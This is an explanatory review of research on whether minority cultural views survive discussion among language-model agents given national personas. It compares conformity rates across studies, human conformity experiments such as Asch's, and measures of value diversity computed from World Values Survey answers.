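# Whether minority cultural views survive discussion among language-model agents

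## What it means for a cultural view to survive a discussion

A program can run many copies of a single language model, give each copy its own instructions, and pass what one writes to the others, so that the copies hold something like a discussion. Researchers call each copy an agent. Early work with groups of agents dealt mostly with mathematics, programming and commonsense reasoning. More recently, researchers have given agents different cultural backgrounds, so that one answers as a Syrian and another as an American, and have had them debate questions on which cultures differ. They hope the outcome will reflect every background in the group. But agents tend to change their answers during the discussion, often toward those of the others, and a view that one agent held at the start may have disappeared by the end.

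Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, give two purposes for culturally mixed groups of agents. The first is to make a chatbot's answers less Western-centred by having the group discuss a question before the chatbot replies, then basing the reply on the group's conclusion. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, found such a slant in three leading models, whose advice on personal dilemmas was more individualist than local survey answers by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale. Japan was the only exception. The second purpose is simulation. Experiments with groups of people are slow and expensive, and diplomats cannot rehearse a negotiation with the actual other side, so agents that behaved like people would be a useful substitute.

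### How a group of agents reaches an answer

A cultural persona is text that a designer adds to an agent's instructions, such as "Answer as a person from India." It doesn't change the trained language model that the agent runs on, called the backbone model. Five agents with five nationalities may well run on the same backbone model, in which case they differ only in those few lines of text.

In an invented example, five agents with Swedish, German, Canadian, Australian and Indian personas consider whether a woman should take a good job abroad when her ageing parents want her to stay near them. The first four answer that she should go, and the Indian agent answers that she should stay. Real people in all five countries disagree about this. "Stay" is the minority view only in the sense that fewer agents in the group hold it than hold the leading answer, even though India has several times the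 population of the other four countries combined.

The procedure used by Baltaji and colleagues is a convenient example of how such a debate runs. Each agent first answers the question privately. The researchers compare this answer with real survey answers from the agent's country and drop any agent whose answer does not fit its persona. The remaining agents then exchange messages, while a chat-manager agent decides who speaks next. The discussion stops as soon as any agent asks to end it. The manager then summarises the discussion and reports one opinion as the group answer. Finally, an interviewing agent privately asks each participant the question again. Another designer might fix the number of rounds, or count votes instead of using a manager.

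To judge whether an agent represents its country, researchers need to know what people there think, and several use the World Values Survey. In repeated waves, its interviewers question samples of people in dozens of countries about topics such as religion, divorce, authority and the roles of men and women. Jeripity Venkata converts a country's average answer x on one item to a scale from 1 to 5, so that it can be compared with a model's answer. The formula is 1 + 4 × (x − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the ends of the item's original answer scale. Researchers can similarly measure how close one agent's answers are to those of its culture (its value alignment), or how far apart the answers within a group are (the group's value diversity).

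A survey average can hide disagreement. A country divided between two strong opposing views can have the same score as one where everybody is lukewarm, and an agent that matches the divided country's average may resemble hardly anyone in it. Survey items also seldom cover the exact question under debate. For a dilemma about an eldest child moving abroad, which is close to the invented one, Jeripity Venkata had to use an item on obedience. When GPT-4o independently matched the dilemmas to survey items, its choices agreed with the author's substantially but not always (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

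### Four ways to lose the dissenting answer

Suppose the group's answer is "she should go", with no mention of any other opinion. This could happen in several ways. The Indian agent may have answered "stay" when alone but written "go" from its first message in the discussion, so that it never expressed its view to the group. It may have argued for staying, given way to the others, and then told the interviewer "stay" again, so that it dropped the view in public but kept it in private. It may have given way and changed its private answer too, so that no agent in the group still holds the view. Or it may have argued for staying through its last message, and the manager left its view out of the summary.

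| What happened to "stay" | Private answer before | In the discussion | Private answer after | Group answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never expressed | Stay | Go throughout | Stay or go | Go |
| Dropped in public only | Stay | Stay, then go | Stay | Go |
| Abandoned in private too | Stay | Stay, then go | Go | Go |
| Left out of the summary | Stay | Stay throughout | Stay | Go |

A researcher who records only group answers cannot tell why a minority view disappeared, and different causes need different remedies. A better rule for writing summaries won't help if the agent holding the view never stated it. If the procedure allows only one option as the group answer, the answer to a four-to-one split will omit the dissenting view, however firmly the dissenter holds it. A minority view can still survive when the group sides with the majority. For example, the group answer may report that four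 agents would tell a woman to go and that the fifth puts her duty to her parents first.

People's public and private answers can also differ. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) had 34 Penn State University students each discuss whether the university should have fired its football coach after a child abuse scandal. The two to four other people in each discussion worked for the experimenters and argued the opposite side. In the discussion and a secret ballot afterward, 33% of the students changed their opinion both aloud and on the ballot, 10% only aloud, 10% only on the ballot, and 47% not at all. Each 10% group was only three or four people, so the exact shares mean little, but all four outcomes occurred. One student told the experimenter that he agreed with the group but refused to admit it in front of them. If an agent behaved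 like him, the transcript would suggest that its original view had survived the discussion when it had not.

The word "private" needs some caution when applied to agents, because an agent's private answer is just more text from the same model in reply to a different prompt. It need not reveal anything more settled than the public answer did, whereas when a student says one thing aloud and then writes another on a ballot, it is natural to suppose that he held back a belief. A model may also answer the same question differently on two occasions with no discussion in between, so some apparent changes of mind will be noise.

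### When a majority is evidence

On many questions, the disappearance of a minority answer would not be a loss, though the example has so far treated the disappearance of "stay" as one. Suppose the five agents had to say which of two countries has the older population, and each agent is right seven times in ten, independently of the others. If four name one country and the fifth names the other, and both answers were equally likely at the outset, the odds that the four are right are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1, so the dissenter has good reason to reconsider. The odds are lower in practice, because agents on the same backbone model share many of their mistakes, but the count is still some evidence about the answer.

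The majority for "go" is not evidence about what the woman should do. Four agents favor "go" because the designer chose Sweden, Germany, Canada and Australia. Other choices could have produced four agents for "stay" without changing the woman's duties or what people in India think of them. The Indian agent's task was to give an answer that a person from India might give, and the Swedish agent's opinion is not evidence about that.

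If moral questions have correct answers, agreement across cultures might count as evidence for them, provided it came from many people who had each thought about the matter. Four copies of a model, each following one line of instruction, are a poor substitute for those people. Some questions about culture do have correct answers, such as how most respondents in India answered a given survey item, or how a guest in a certain country should behave at the table. An agent can be plainly wrong about these, and a correction is welcome, but it should be based on knowledge of the country concerned and not on how many agents of other nationalities disagree.

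An agent can still have good reason to change its answer to a question that depends on culture. If the Canadian agent points out that the parents live on what their daughter earns, and that the job abroad pays three times as much, the Indian agent could be persuaded to answer "go" without giving up anything its persona values, since duty to her parents is now a reason to go. If the Indian agent switches because it has seen four answers against its own, whatever the reasons behind them, it has conformed.

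A transcript may not show whether someone changed their view because of the arguments or because of the group. Researchers can separate the two by presenting the arguments without the group, or the group's answers without the arguments. Mallinson and Hatemi took the first approach, having another 24 students read the same facts and a summary of the same counter-arguments alone. Of these students, 8% changed their opinion, compared with 38% of those who took part in the discussion (the breakdown above implies 43%, so the figures do not quite match). The comparison is rough because 16 of the 34 discussants came from a pilot without random assignment, and because people in a half-hour live discussion can answer objections that a written summary cannot. Even so, it seems unlikely that the content of the arguments accounts for all the changes of opinion in the discussion.

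### People in the dissenter's position

The classic experiments on a lone dissenter removed arguments altogether. The psychologist Solomon Asch seated a student among seven or so accomplices and asked everyone to say aloud, in turn, which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of 18 trials the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, explains that they were told to speak clearly and firmly but not to take issue with the student. The student therefore had only the number of opposing opinions to go on. People judging the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, reports that under pressure 123 students went along with the wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices. Later accounts often put the figure at about 32%. About a quarter of the students never yielded, and *Manufacturing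 Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of how social psychologists present such findings, rightly stresses that some 68% of the responses were independent.

The students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two, 31.8% against three and 35.1% against four, and larger majorities hardly raised the figure. Having an ally mattered far more than the size of the majority. In Asch's 1955 account, errors fell to a quarter of their former level when one other person in the room gave the correct answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), citing his first report of 1951, gives the drop as from about 32% to 5.5%. Errors also dropped, to 9%, when the other dissenter chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's. If agents behaved like Asch's students, one Indian agent against four others would be in about the worst position possible, and a second dissenter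 of almost any opinion would help a great deal.

An ally may well do little to help a language model keep its answer against a majority. Soffer and colleagues asked twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) questions with a correct answer, and showed them the unanimous wrong answers of seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. The rate was 16.7% when all the participants were labelled as members of the model's own group, and 16.4% when an ally from that group gave the correct answer. A correct ally from the other group raised it to 21.4%. An ally noticeably lowered the rate only when it shared the model's group and the majority did not, and in that case the rate was already low, falling from 7.6% to 5.2%.

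People yield to group pressure even on matters of opinion, where no answer can be proved wrong. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, tested students in Bern on Asch's line task, which has a correct answer, and on five political questions. On the line task, 33% of answers under group pressure were wrong. On the political questions, the share answering yes was on average 38 percentage points higher when the rest of the group had all said yes than when they had all said no. For example, 72% said yes to more power for trade unions in the first case and 29% in the second. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 38-point difference combines a push toward yes with a push toward no.

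How much people yield to a majority varies by country. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments with Asch's task, covering 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The rate of conformity averaged 29% and ranged from 0% to 60%. In the United States, it had declined since the 1950s. Conformity was higher in collectivist countries, where people tend to put the goals of their family or group before their own, and this held on three separate surveys of national values. Culture predicted conformity better than the size of the majority did. But the evidence from outside the United States is thin, since 97 of the experiments took place in the United States and ten of the other countries contributed only one each. Bond and Smith also doubt that "conformity" is the right word everywhere, because people who value harmony may consider it tactful to agree aloud while disagreeing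 in private.

This is a problem for anyone who wants one group of agents to serve both purposes that Baltaji and colleagues describe. If the pattern extends to India, where none of the pooled experiments took place, an Indian agent that defers politely to the other four might accurately simulate a person in that position. But if a chatbot's designer included the agent so that its view would reach the user, the same deference defeats that purpose.

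## National personas debating in groups of five

Baltaji and colleagues were the first to measure closely how often an agent in the Indian agent's position yields to the group. All their agents ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model that several generations of models have since replaced, so the percentages are out of date. The design is less dated. The researchers collected private answers before and after the discussion, as well as the group's answer, and anyone running such an experiment today still faces the problems they met.

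### From a survey question to a group of five

The questions were about international relations and came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice items from cross-national surveys. The workshop version of the paper, *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (2024), includes one worked example, on whether Ukraine should join the European Union within ten years. Eleven agents with European nationalities each answered alone. Eight were in favor, and the French, Hungarian and Italian agents were against.

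The researchers used a cross-entropy loss to decide which agents to drop for misrepresenting their country. For a single chosen option, this loss is −log q, where q is the share of the country's respondents who chose that option. With base-2 logarithms, an answer that 60% of respondents gave scores 0.74, and one that 5% gave scores 4.32.

Without this screening, a "minority view" could be a mistake about the country. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave six recent models Korean personas without screening them this way. The personas' answers differed from those of Korean survey respondents by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. When one demographic group in the survey favored a policy more than another did, each model's personas failed to reproduce the direction of the difference in at least half of cases.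 Screening gives some assurance that a dissenter starts with an answer that people in its country give, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to give that answer again.

To sort the groups by how much they disagreed, Baltaji and colleagues computed the Shannon entropy of the five first answers:

S = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o)

Here p(o) is the share of agents in the group that gave answer o, and the sum runs over all the different answers in the group. For a four-to-one split the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives

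S = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8) − (0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.72

The entropy S is 0 when all five agents agree, and log₂ 5, or 2.32, when all five differ. Five agents can divide in seven ways, each with its own value of S, so in groups of this size S only identifies the split. It doesn't reflect how far apart the answers are. One question asked for an opinion of India, with options from "very favorable" to "very unfavorable". If four agents chose "very favorable", S would be 0.72 whether the fifth chose "somewhat favorable" or "very unfavorable".

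For each question, the researchers picked five agents whose answers split in whichever way had the fewest groups so far. Even so, they ended up with 389 unanimous debates and only 34 in which all five agents differed. For the Ukraine question, they picked a group that split four to one, with the Bulgarian, Slovak, Polish and Spanish agents in favor and the Italian agent against.

Some groups debated, with each agent instructed to take a stance, defend it and counter the others' arguments. Other groups collaborated toward a joint decision. In the first preprint, Baltaji and colleagues mention that the chat manager had a national persona too, which is an odd choice for a moderator that also writes the summary.

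The Bulgarian agent opened the Ukraine debate with five arguments for admission. The Italian agent disagreed, citing Ukraine's weak economy, its political instability, the danger of a conflict with Russia and the EU's fatigue with new members. The Spanish agent argued for admission, the Polish agent summarized the positions, and the Italian agent ended the discussion. The Slovak agent never spoke. The group answer was "favor", and all five agents, including the Italian one, were in favor when interviewed privately afterward.

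The Italian agent's only argument in front of the others was against admission. It changed its answer only in the interview, much as some of Mallinson and Hatemi's students changed their opinion only on the secret ballot. Anyone reading the transcript alone would conclude that the agent had held firm. "Four-to-one" describes the agents' private answers before the debate, but only two agents had argued against the Italian agent by the time it finished.

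### What became of the lone dissenters

The published tables of results are inconsistent. In the proceedings, two columns appear to be swapped. As labelled, they imply that when all five agents began with the same answer and an agent kept it, the group gave a different answer 80% of the time. On their poster for the same workshop, Baltaji and colleagues put the columns the other way round and also give new figures throughout. There, 87% of those agents match the group answer, which is far easier to believe. The table below uses the poster's figures for debates, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

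| First answers in the group | Whose answer | Changed private answer | Share of changes matching the group answer | Changed to the group answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five the same | Any agent | 14.53% | 59.78% | 8.7% |
| Four to one | The lone dissenter | 45.95% | 88.24% | 40.5% |
| Four to one | The majority | 31.26% | 67.87% | 21.2% |
| Three to two | The pair | 43.54% | 79.12% | 34.4% |
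| Three to two | The majority | 31.30% | 69.23% | 21.7% |
| Three, one and one | A single agent | 54.55% | 76.19% | 41.6% |
| All five different | Any agent | 74.39% | 69.67% | 51.8% |

Nearly half of the lone dissenters gave a different private answer after the debate. About 41% of all lone dissenters adopted the group's answer in private as well as in public. The percentages fit a count of 222 dissenters, of whom 102 changed their private answer and 90 changed it to the group's.

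Of the 54% of lone dissenters that kept their answer, nearly half (46.67%) were in groups that reported that answer as the group's, which is about 25% of all lone dissenters. A majority vote would never have selected the dissenter's answer, and reporting the first answer of one randomly chosen agent would have selected it 20% of the time. This somewhat supports the researchers' claim that discussion can lead to collective decisions that reflect more than the dominant opinion.

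This support is weaker than it looks, because the group answers were unreliable. According to the same table, even when all five agents started with the same answer, the group reported a different one in about 20% of cases. Some of these changes may reflect new opinions that emerged during the debate. Others are probably mistakes, since the researchers acknowledge that agents sometimes erred in summarizing replies and producing the collective answer. On a question with two options, a mistaken summary of a four-to-one debate will usually favor the dissenter, so a minority view can appear in the group answer by accident without having survived the discussion in any useful sense.

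In another 29% of cases, the lone dissenter kept its answer and the group reported a different one. Baltaji and colleagues propose interviewing the agents privately after the discussion, which in these cases reveals the dissenting answer that the group answer left out. But the interviews can't recover the original answers of the 41% of dissenters that had converted by then. The private answers from before the debate include every minority view, so they are the better source for a designer who only wants to know which answers the personas give. The interviews are more useful for finding out which answers hold up after the agents have seen the arguments.

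Having an ally made little difference. Members of a two-agent minority changed their answer in 43.54% of cases, compared with 45.95% for lone dissenters, a gap small enough to be due to chance. People in Asch's experiments, by contrast, yielded far less when someone else also broke with the majority. The researchers write that agents in such a pair are more likely to hold on to their opinions "but still convert to the majority". This wording wrongly suggests that they usually convert, since 56% kept their answer and only about 34% changed to the group answer.

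A similar problem affects the poster's statement that being a lone dissenter is the strongest predictor of changing one's answer to align with the majority. Lone dissenters have the highest figure in the fourth column, but that column leaves out the agents that did not change their answer. When all agents in each position are counted, the share that moved to the group answer was slightly higher for single agents in three-one-one groups (41.6%) than for lone dissenters, and higher still for agents in groups where all five differed (51.8%).

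In groups that began with five different answers, three-quarters of the agents changed their answer. This is hard to explain by majority pressure, because these groups had no majority. Baltaji and colleagues interpret it to mean that any opposing opinion can move an agent. Another possibility is that GPT-3.5-Turbo had no settled answer to these questions for any nationality, which would explain both the initial disagreement and the later changes.

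### How much of the change was conformity

In groups that were unanimous at the start, 14.53% of agents still changed their private answer, and majority opposition cannot explain those changes. If lone dissenters were equally likely to change for reasons unrelated to the debate, about 31 of the 46 percentage points could be attributed to the debate.

But unanimous groups are a lenient comparison, because they tend to form on questions where the model gives the same answer whatever the nationality and is likely to repeat it. Majority members in the four-to-one groups answered the same questions as the lone dissenters, and 31.26% of them changed their answers. The dissenters' rate was only about 15 percentage points higher. This comparison may be too strict, because the dissenters' arguments presumably persuaded some of the majority.

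Selection could produce part of the remaining difference without any social influence. Suppose GPT-3.5-Turbo, answering as an Italian, favors Ukraine's admission seven times in ten and opposes it three times in ten, whatever the other agents say. In a group where the others favor admission, the Italian agent is the lone dissenter only when the model happens to answer "oppose". If the researchers asked again, it would switch to "favor" seven times in ten, while a majority member with the same tendencies would switch to "oppose" three times in ten. Dissenters would then change most, majority members less and unanimous groups least, which is the order in the table. Choosing agents because their first answer matched a survey, and then choosing groups because they had a rare split, makes this kind of reversal more likely.

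The high share of changes that match the group answer also does not settle whether the group caused them. When a question has two options and the group reports the majority's answer, a dissenter that changes its answer for any reason then agrees with the group.

The wording of the question also changed. In the worked example, the first prompt told the agents to answer independently, and the interview prompt told them to "think step by step" and answer. Reasoning before answering may change a model's choice, with or without a debate in between.

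To separate these causes, an experimenter needs to ask the same agents again without the discussion, as *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) does. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions that have correct answers. On the 1,040 usable questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again in three separate runs: once after reconsidering alone, once after seeing the other agents' answers, and once after seeing their reasoning too. Peers cannot have caused the changes in the first run. Baltaji and colleagues did not include a run where agents reconsidered alone, so their figures give only an upper limit on conformity.

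They also tried to measure conformity that agents show only in public, but their results are weak evidence of it. By their definition, an agent conforms when it expresses its teammates' opinion in the discussion but gives a different one in private both before and after. They recorded how often an agent's answer during the discussion differed from its final private answer. Among agents that kept their private answer, the rate was 0.73 for lone dissenters and 0.84 for members of groups that began unanimous, who had no opposing majority to conform to.

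This measure can't mainly reflect peer pressure. It may include agents that never spoke, like the Slovak agent in the Ukraine debate, or messages that contained an argument but no choice of option. The researchers report that some agents returned to their original answer in the interview after saying something else in the discussion, but the table doesn't show how many did so because of the group. It also doesn't show whether the 29% of lone dissenters whose view was missing only from the group answer had fallen silent, given way in public or been left out of the summary.

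### The opening speaker

The agent that spoke first influenced the group answer more than the other agents did. This effect held at every level of disagreement, but it weakened as the group's initial answers became more diverse, and it was weaker in debates than in collaborations. If the manager called on a dissenter first, the minority view should have had a better chance than usual of influencing the group answer.

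Dissenters often failed to use the opening turn to argue for their own view. Baltaji and colleagues found that the first speaker's opening message frequently gave a different answer from the one it had given in private, even though it had seen only the other participants' nationalities and none of their opinions. It tended to move toward the group's most common private answer, and did so more often in diverse groups. In the invented example, the Indian agent would read that it was about to talk with a Swede, a German, a Canadian and an Australian, and begin by arguing that the woman should go.

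The researchers call this conformity to perceived peer pressure. They suggest that a language model treats the other participants as part of the text it continues. Each nationality named in that text may prompt the model to produce opinions it associates with that nationality, and the agent's own is only one of several. If so, telling the agents each other's nationalities could cause a minority view to be lost.

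Random variation would again produce much the same result. If an opener's answer is partly a new random sample of the model's usual answers to that question, it will most often be the most common one. It will also change more often in diverse groups, because those groups form on questions where the model's answers vary. The opener's task had also changed, from picking an option from a list to arguing a case in prose. A simple test would give openers the same debate instructions, first without the other nationalities and then with different ones. If the nationalities matter, the opener's answer should change with them.

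### Debate, collaboration and borrowed nationalities

In the proceedings, Baltaji and colleagues report that agents instructed to defend their views kept them less well than agents instructed to collaborate, a result they describe as counterintuitive. The revised figures on the poster remove most of this effect, at least if the collaboration figures in the proceedings still stand, since the poster doesn't give new ones.

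| Agents that changed their private answer | Debate, proceedings | Debate, poster | Collaboration, proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous group | 28.99% | 14.53% | 15.49% |
| Lone dissenter | 53.46% | 45.95% | 43.51% |
| Two-agent minority | 58.87% | 43.54% | 39.71% |
| All five different | 81.18% | 74.39% | 67.37% |

In the proceedings' figures, agents in unanimous groups were almost twice as likely to change their views when told to debate as when told to collaborate. The poster's figures show no difference in those groups, and lone dissenters were only about two percentage points more likely to change in a debate. So the experiment gives little reason to think that either instruction protects a minority view better.

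The revision had an even larger effect on two stranger kinds of inconstancy. In the first, which the researchers call impersonation, an agent takes on another nationality. In the proceedings' transcript of the Ukraine debate, the Spanish agent sends a message that reads only "French Agent" and then argues for admission "as the French agent". The group had no French agent, and the one that had answered alone earlier was against admission. The paper's record of the final interviews also lists a French agent in place of the Spanish one.

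Baltaji and colleagues looked for such cases by searching for messages in which an agent introduced itself with the wrong nationality. In the proceedings, they report them in 3.12% of debate messages and 0.26% of collaboration messages. On the poster, they instead report one case in every 2,000 collaboration messages and a third of that rate for debate. That lowers the debate rate from about one message in 32 to one in 6,000, and puts it below the collaboration rate instead of above it. The figure of "at least 3 percent" of debate interactions in the proceedings' discussion refers to the earlier count.

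The second kind is confabulation, which the researchers define as a final private answer that the agent had not given before and that no agent had proposed in the discussion. The revision lowered this rate too, from 15.59% to 1.1% in debates and from 8.85% to 1.64% in collaborations, so it is again now lower in debates than in collaborations. The abstract in the proceedings says that debate instructions increase inconstancy, but neither of the revised rates supports that.

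On the revised figures, both failures were rare. But the search would miss an agent that argued like a member of another nation without naming that nation, which is just as damaging to the survival of a cultural view. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) looked for a broader failure, in which an agent abandons its assigned role and mirrors its partner. They ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents, mostly about transactions. Depending on the model and the subject, up to 70% of conversations contained this failure, and the rate was still 32.8% among advanced reasoning models. It appeared mainly after seven or more agent turns. The roles were not national, and an agent that abandons the role of a buyer might not abandon an Italian persona. Still, newer models may also have this problem, particularly in discussions longer than the short exchange about Ukraine.

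### Newer models and the missing control

Nobody seems to have rerun this experiment on a newer model. Jang and colleagues come closest, and they included the control that it lacked. They had six agents with Korean personas discuss a policy question for three rounds, with three agents on each side. Their models included GPT-6-sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude-Haiku-5.5. After each round, every agent chose a side again, and the choice never appeared in the conversation.

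Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides over the three rounds. When the researchers asked the question again without any discussion, an average of 16% of answers changed, ranging from 5% to 30% across models. That average is close to the 14.53% in Baltaji and colleagues' unanimous groups, but the two procedures are too different for the similarity to mean much.

Jang and colleagues also ran "sealed monologues", in which each agent wrote its contributions as before but saw only its own earlier ones. In five of the six models, the rooms ended with nearly the same average division of opinion as in the real debates. Peers did affect individual rooms, by about a third of an agent per room beyond chance variation, mostly on the one question that divided the personas fairly evenly. But much of the movement that looked like persuasion also happened when agents couldn't see their peers' contributions.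 An agent may change its answer just by writing several paragraphs about a policy.

This makes it harder to attribute the 2024 figures to conformity. The unanimous groups and the re-asked agents show how much answers vary between occasions, but only the monologues show what happens when an agent argues at length alone. If GPT-3.5-Turbo behaved like the newer models, some of the 41% of lone dissenters that converted would have done so without hearing from any peers. However, Jang and colleagues did not test a lone dissenter, and all the agents in their discussions had Korean personas. An agent might respond more to its peers when all four disagree with it and have foreign personas than when it is in an evenly divided group of Korean personas.

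*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) at first seems to point the other way. Groups of ten agents with firmly held opinions went through 20 rounds with or without discussion. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 moved a median of 0.53 units on the opinion scale with discussion and 0.22 without it. With discussion, 20% of them crossed the midpoint, and without it none did. Discussion did not increase movement among GPT-4.1 agents, which moved an average of 0.16 units with it and 0.19 without.

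The Claude result isn't good evidence of peer influence, because the control removed the step of writing arguments along with the other agents' messages. Some of the extra movement could be the effect that Jang and colleagues found in their monologues. An experiment that kept the writing step and removed only the other agents' messages would show how much of the movement came from that effect.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested pairs or trios of recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. The agents had no national personas. Their final choice matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, so they changed their answers much less than GPT-3.5-Turbo had, probably partly because they had less to disagree about. When given no instruction about tone, they reported strong agreement with 65% to 92% of the messages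 they answered. They could also see their initial answers throughout the debate.

Qian's results also bear on the choice between debate and collaboration. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to seek common ground, and in 10% to 19% when told to stress-test each other's positions. Yet few of them changed their answer to the original question during the debate. Telling agents to argue harder may make the discussion livelier without changing how likely their answers are to last.

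## Agents shown other cultures' survey answers

In *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents answered survey questions by choosing a number, saw which numbers agents from other cultures had chosen, and answered again. They exchanged no arguments, so like the students in Asch's line experiments, each agent had only the others' answers to go on. If an agent changed its answer, neither another agent's argument nor the act of writing out a new position had persuaded it.

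The researchers measured how far apart the whole group's answers were before and after, but did not record which agents gave way. Most earlier research on cultural values in language models had measured only value alignment. Xu and colleagues propose measuring value diversity as well, because five agents might each come fairly close to their countries' answers and still give much the same answers as each other.

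### Measuring how far apart a group is

Xu and colleagues instructed each agent, in two sentences, that it was a respondent from a certain country and should answer according to the typical values of that culture. The questions came from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covered 57 countries between 2017 and 2020. The researchers kept 223 of its 260 questions about values and dropped the other 37, which dealt with details of daily life.

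The answer options run in order, for example from strong agreement to strong disagreement, so the researchers could treat each answer as a number. In the formulas below, xₖ is an agent's answer to question k, and μₖ is the most common answer to that question among survey respondents in the agent's country. Δₖ is the largest possible difference between two answers, which is 3 on a four-point question. All sums run over the questions. The value alignment of one agent is

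Align(x, μ) = 1 − √(Σ(xₖ − μₖ)²) / √(ΣΔₖ²)

An agent that always gives its country's most common answer scores 1. The alignment of a group is the average over its agents.

The distance between two agents, with answers x and y, uses the same fraction:

Div(x, y) = √(Σ(xₖ − yₖ)²) / √(ΣΔₖ²)

Pairwise diversity is the average of this distance over all pairs of agents. A group of N agents has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so

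Pairwise diversity = (sum of Div over all pairs) / (N(N − 1)/2)

Structural diversity averages fewer distances. If the agents were towns and the distances were the lengths of possible roads, the shortest network connecting every town would have N − 1 roads. Mathematicians call this network the minimum spanning tree, and

Structural diversity = (sum of Div over the links in the tree) / (N − 1)

Suppose three agents answer two four-point questions. Agent A answers (1, 4), B answers (4, 1) and C answers (2, 3). The largest possible difference on each question is 3, so the denominator is √(9 + 9) = √18. A and C differ by one point on each question, so the distance between them is √2/√18, or 0.333. The table also shows what happens if B changes its answers to (3, 2).

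| | B answers (4, 1) | B answers (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between A and B | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Distance between A and C | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Distance between B and C | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Pairwise diversity | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| Structural diversity | 0.500 | 0.333 |

The tree links A to C and C to B. It leaves out the long distance between A and B because C already connects them. Xu and colleagues regard many pairwise distances as redundant in this way. They consider structural diversity the sharper measure but mostly report the pairwise measure because it is easier to read.

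Questions with longer scales count for more because the formulas add up squared differences in raw points. The World Values Survey uses ten-point scales for some questions, such as whether divorce is justifiable. Two agents at opposite ends of a ten-point scale add 81 to the sum, as much as complete disagreement on nine four-point questions.

### Before the agents saw each other's answers

The main groups had five agents, with Brazilian, Chinese, Mexican, Nigerian and New Zealand personas. Xu and colleagues chose these cultures because they differ substantially. They ran the group on each of 18 backbone models released between July 2024 and April 2026, and multiplied the diversity scores by 100. For a human reference, they put the most common survey answers in the five countries into the same formulas. These are some of the results:

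| Backbone model | Pairwise diversity | Structural diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.12 | 29.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.98 | 29.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.43 | 25.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.44 | 22.36 |
| Grok 3 | 25.18 | 19.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.06 | 19.54 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.44 | 16.19 |
| Human reference | 44.07 | 39.37 |

None of the 18 groups reached the human reference for pairwise diversity. They averaged 28.75, about 15 points below it, and the best group was about 8 points below. Newer models did not consistently score higher. For example, GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored slightly below GPT-4o mini, from July 2024.

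Some of this shortfall may come from using each country's most common answer as the reference. Suppose 30% of people in one country answer 1 on a ten-point question and the average is 4, while in another country 30% answer 10 and the average is 7. The most common answers are nine points apart, but the averages are only three apart. An agent told to give a typical answer could reasonably choose something near the average, and a group of such agents would look too uniform compared with the reference. The reference also omits all disagreement within each country, so 44.07 is the distance between five national summaries, not five people. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that one answer from a model is a poor match for the majority answer of a large population.

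A high diversity score is not necessarily a good sign. Two agents answering at random would be about 53 apart on four-point questions and 45 apart on ten-point ones, both more than the human reference. Random variation also adds to the scores of real groups. To estimate how much, the researchers gave all five agents the Chinese persona, so that any remaining diversity had nothing to do with culture. Across nine models, pairwise diversity then ranged from 4.57 to 15.21 according to the paper's appendix, or from 6.98 to 15.21 according to its main text.

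Subtracting these figures directly from the multicultural groups' scores would be wrong. If the random part of an answer is unrelated to the cultural part, the two distances combine roughly like the short sides of a right triangle. A group with a score of 28.75 and a noise score of 10 would have an underlying diversity of √(28.75² − 10²), or about 27, so the noise would have added less than two points.

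### Why alignment does not guarantee diversity

Across the 18 models, diversity and alignment had a correlation of −0.12. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different things, but the correlation alone is weak evidence for that. With so few models, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so the relationship could be fairly strongly negative or moderately positive.

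If all five agents gave the average of the five countries' answers to every question, the group would have no diversity. The average squared distance from five points to their common average is 0.4 times the average squared distance between pairs, so a typical agent would be about √0.4 × 0.44 = 0.28 from its own country. The group's alignment would still be about 0.72.

Very high alignment limits how uniform a group can be. If each agent is only 0.10 from its country's answers, two agents can be at most 0.20 closer together than their countries are, which keeps the group's diversity above 24 on the 100-point scale. At lower alignment, diversity can vary much more from group to group. The Grok 3 agents were close to their countries' answers but also close to each other, while the Gemini 2.5 Pro agents were the most diverse but less well aligned. A designer who chose a model by alignment alone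 could therefore end up with five national personas that hardly disagree.

### Mixing models and changing the cultures

Five agents running on the same model share its tendencies, so Xu and colleagues also let the agents in a group run on different models. With 18 models available for each of five personas, there are 18⁵ possible groups, or about 1.89 million. The agents answered separately, so scoring every group only required combining 90 sets of answers.

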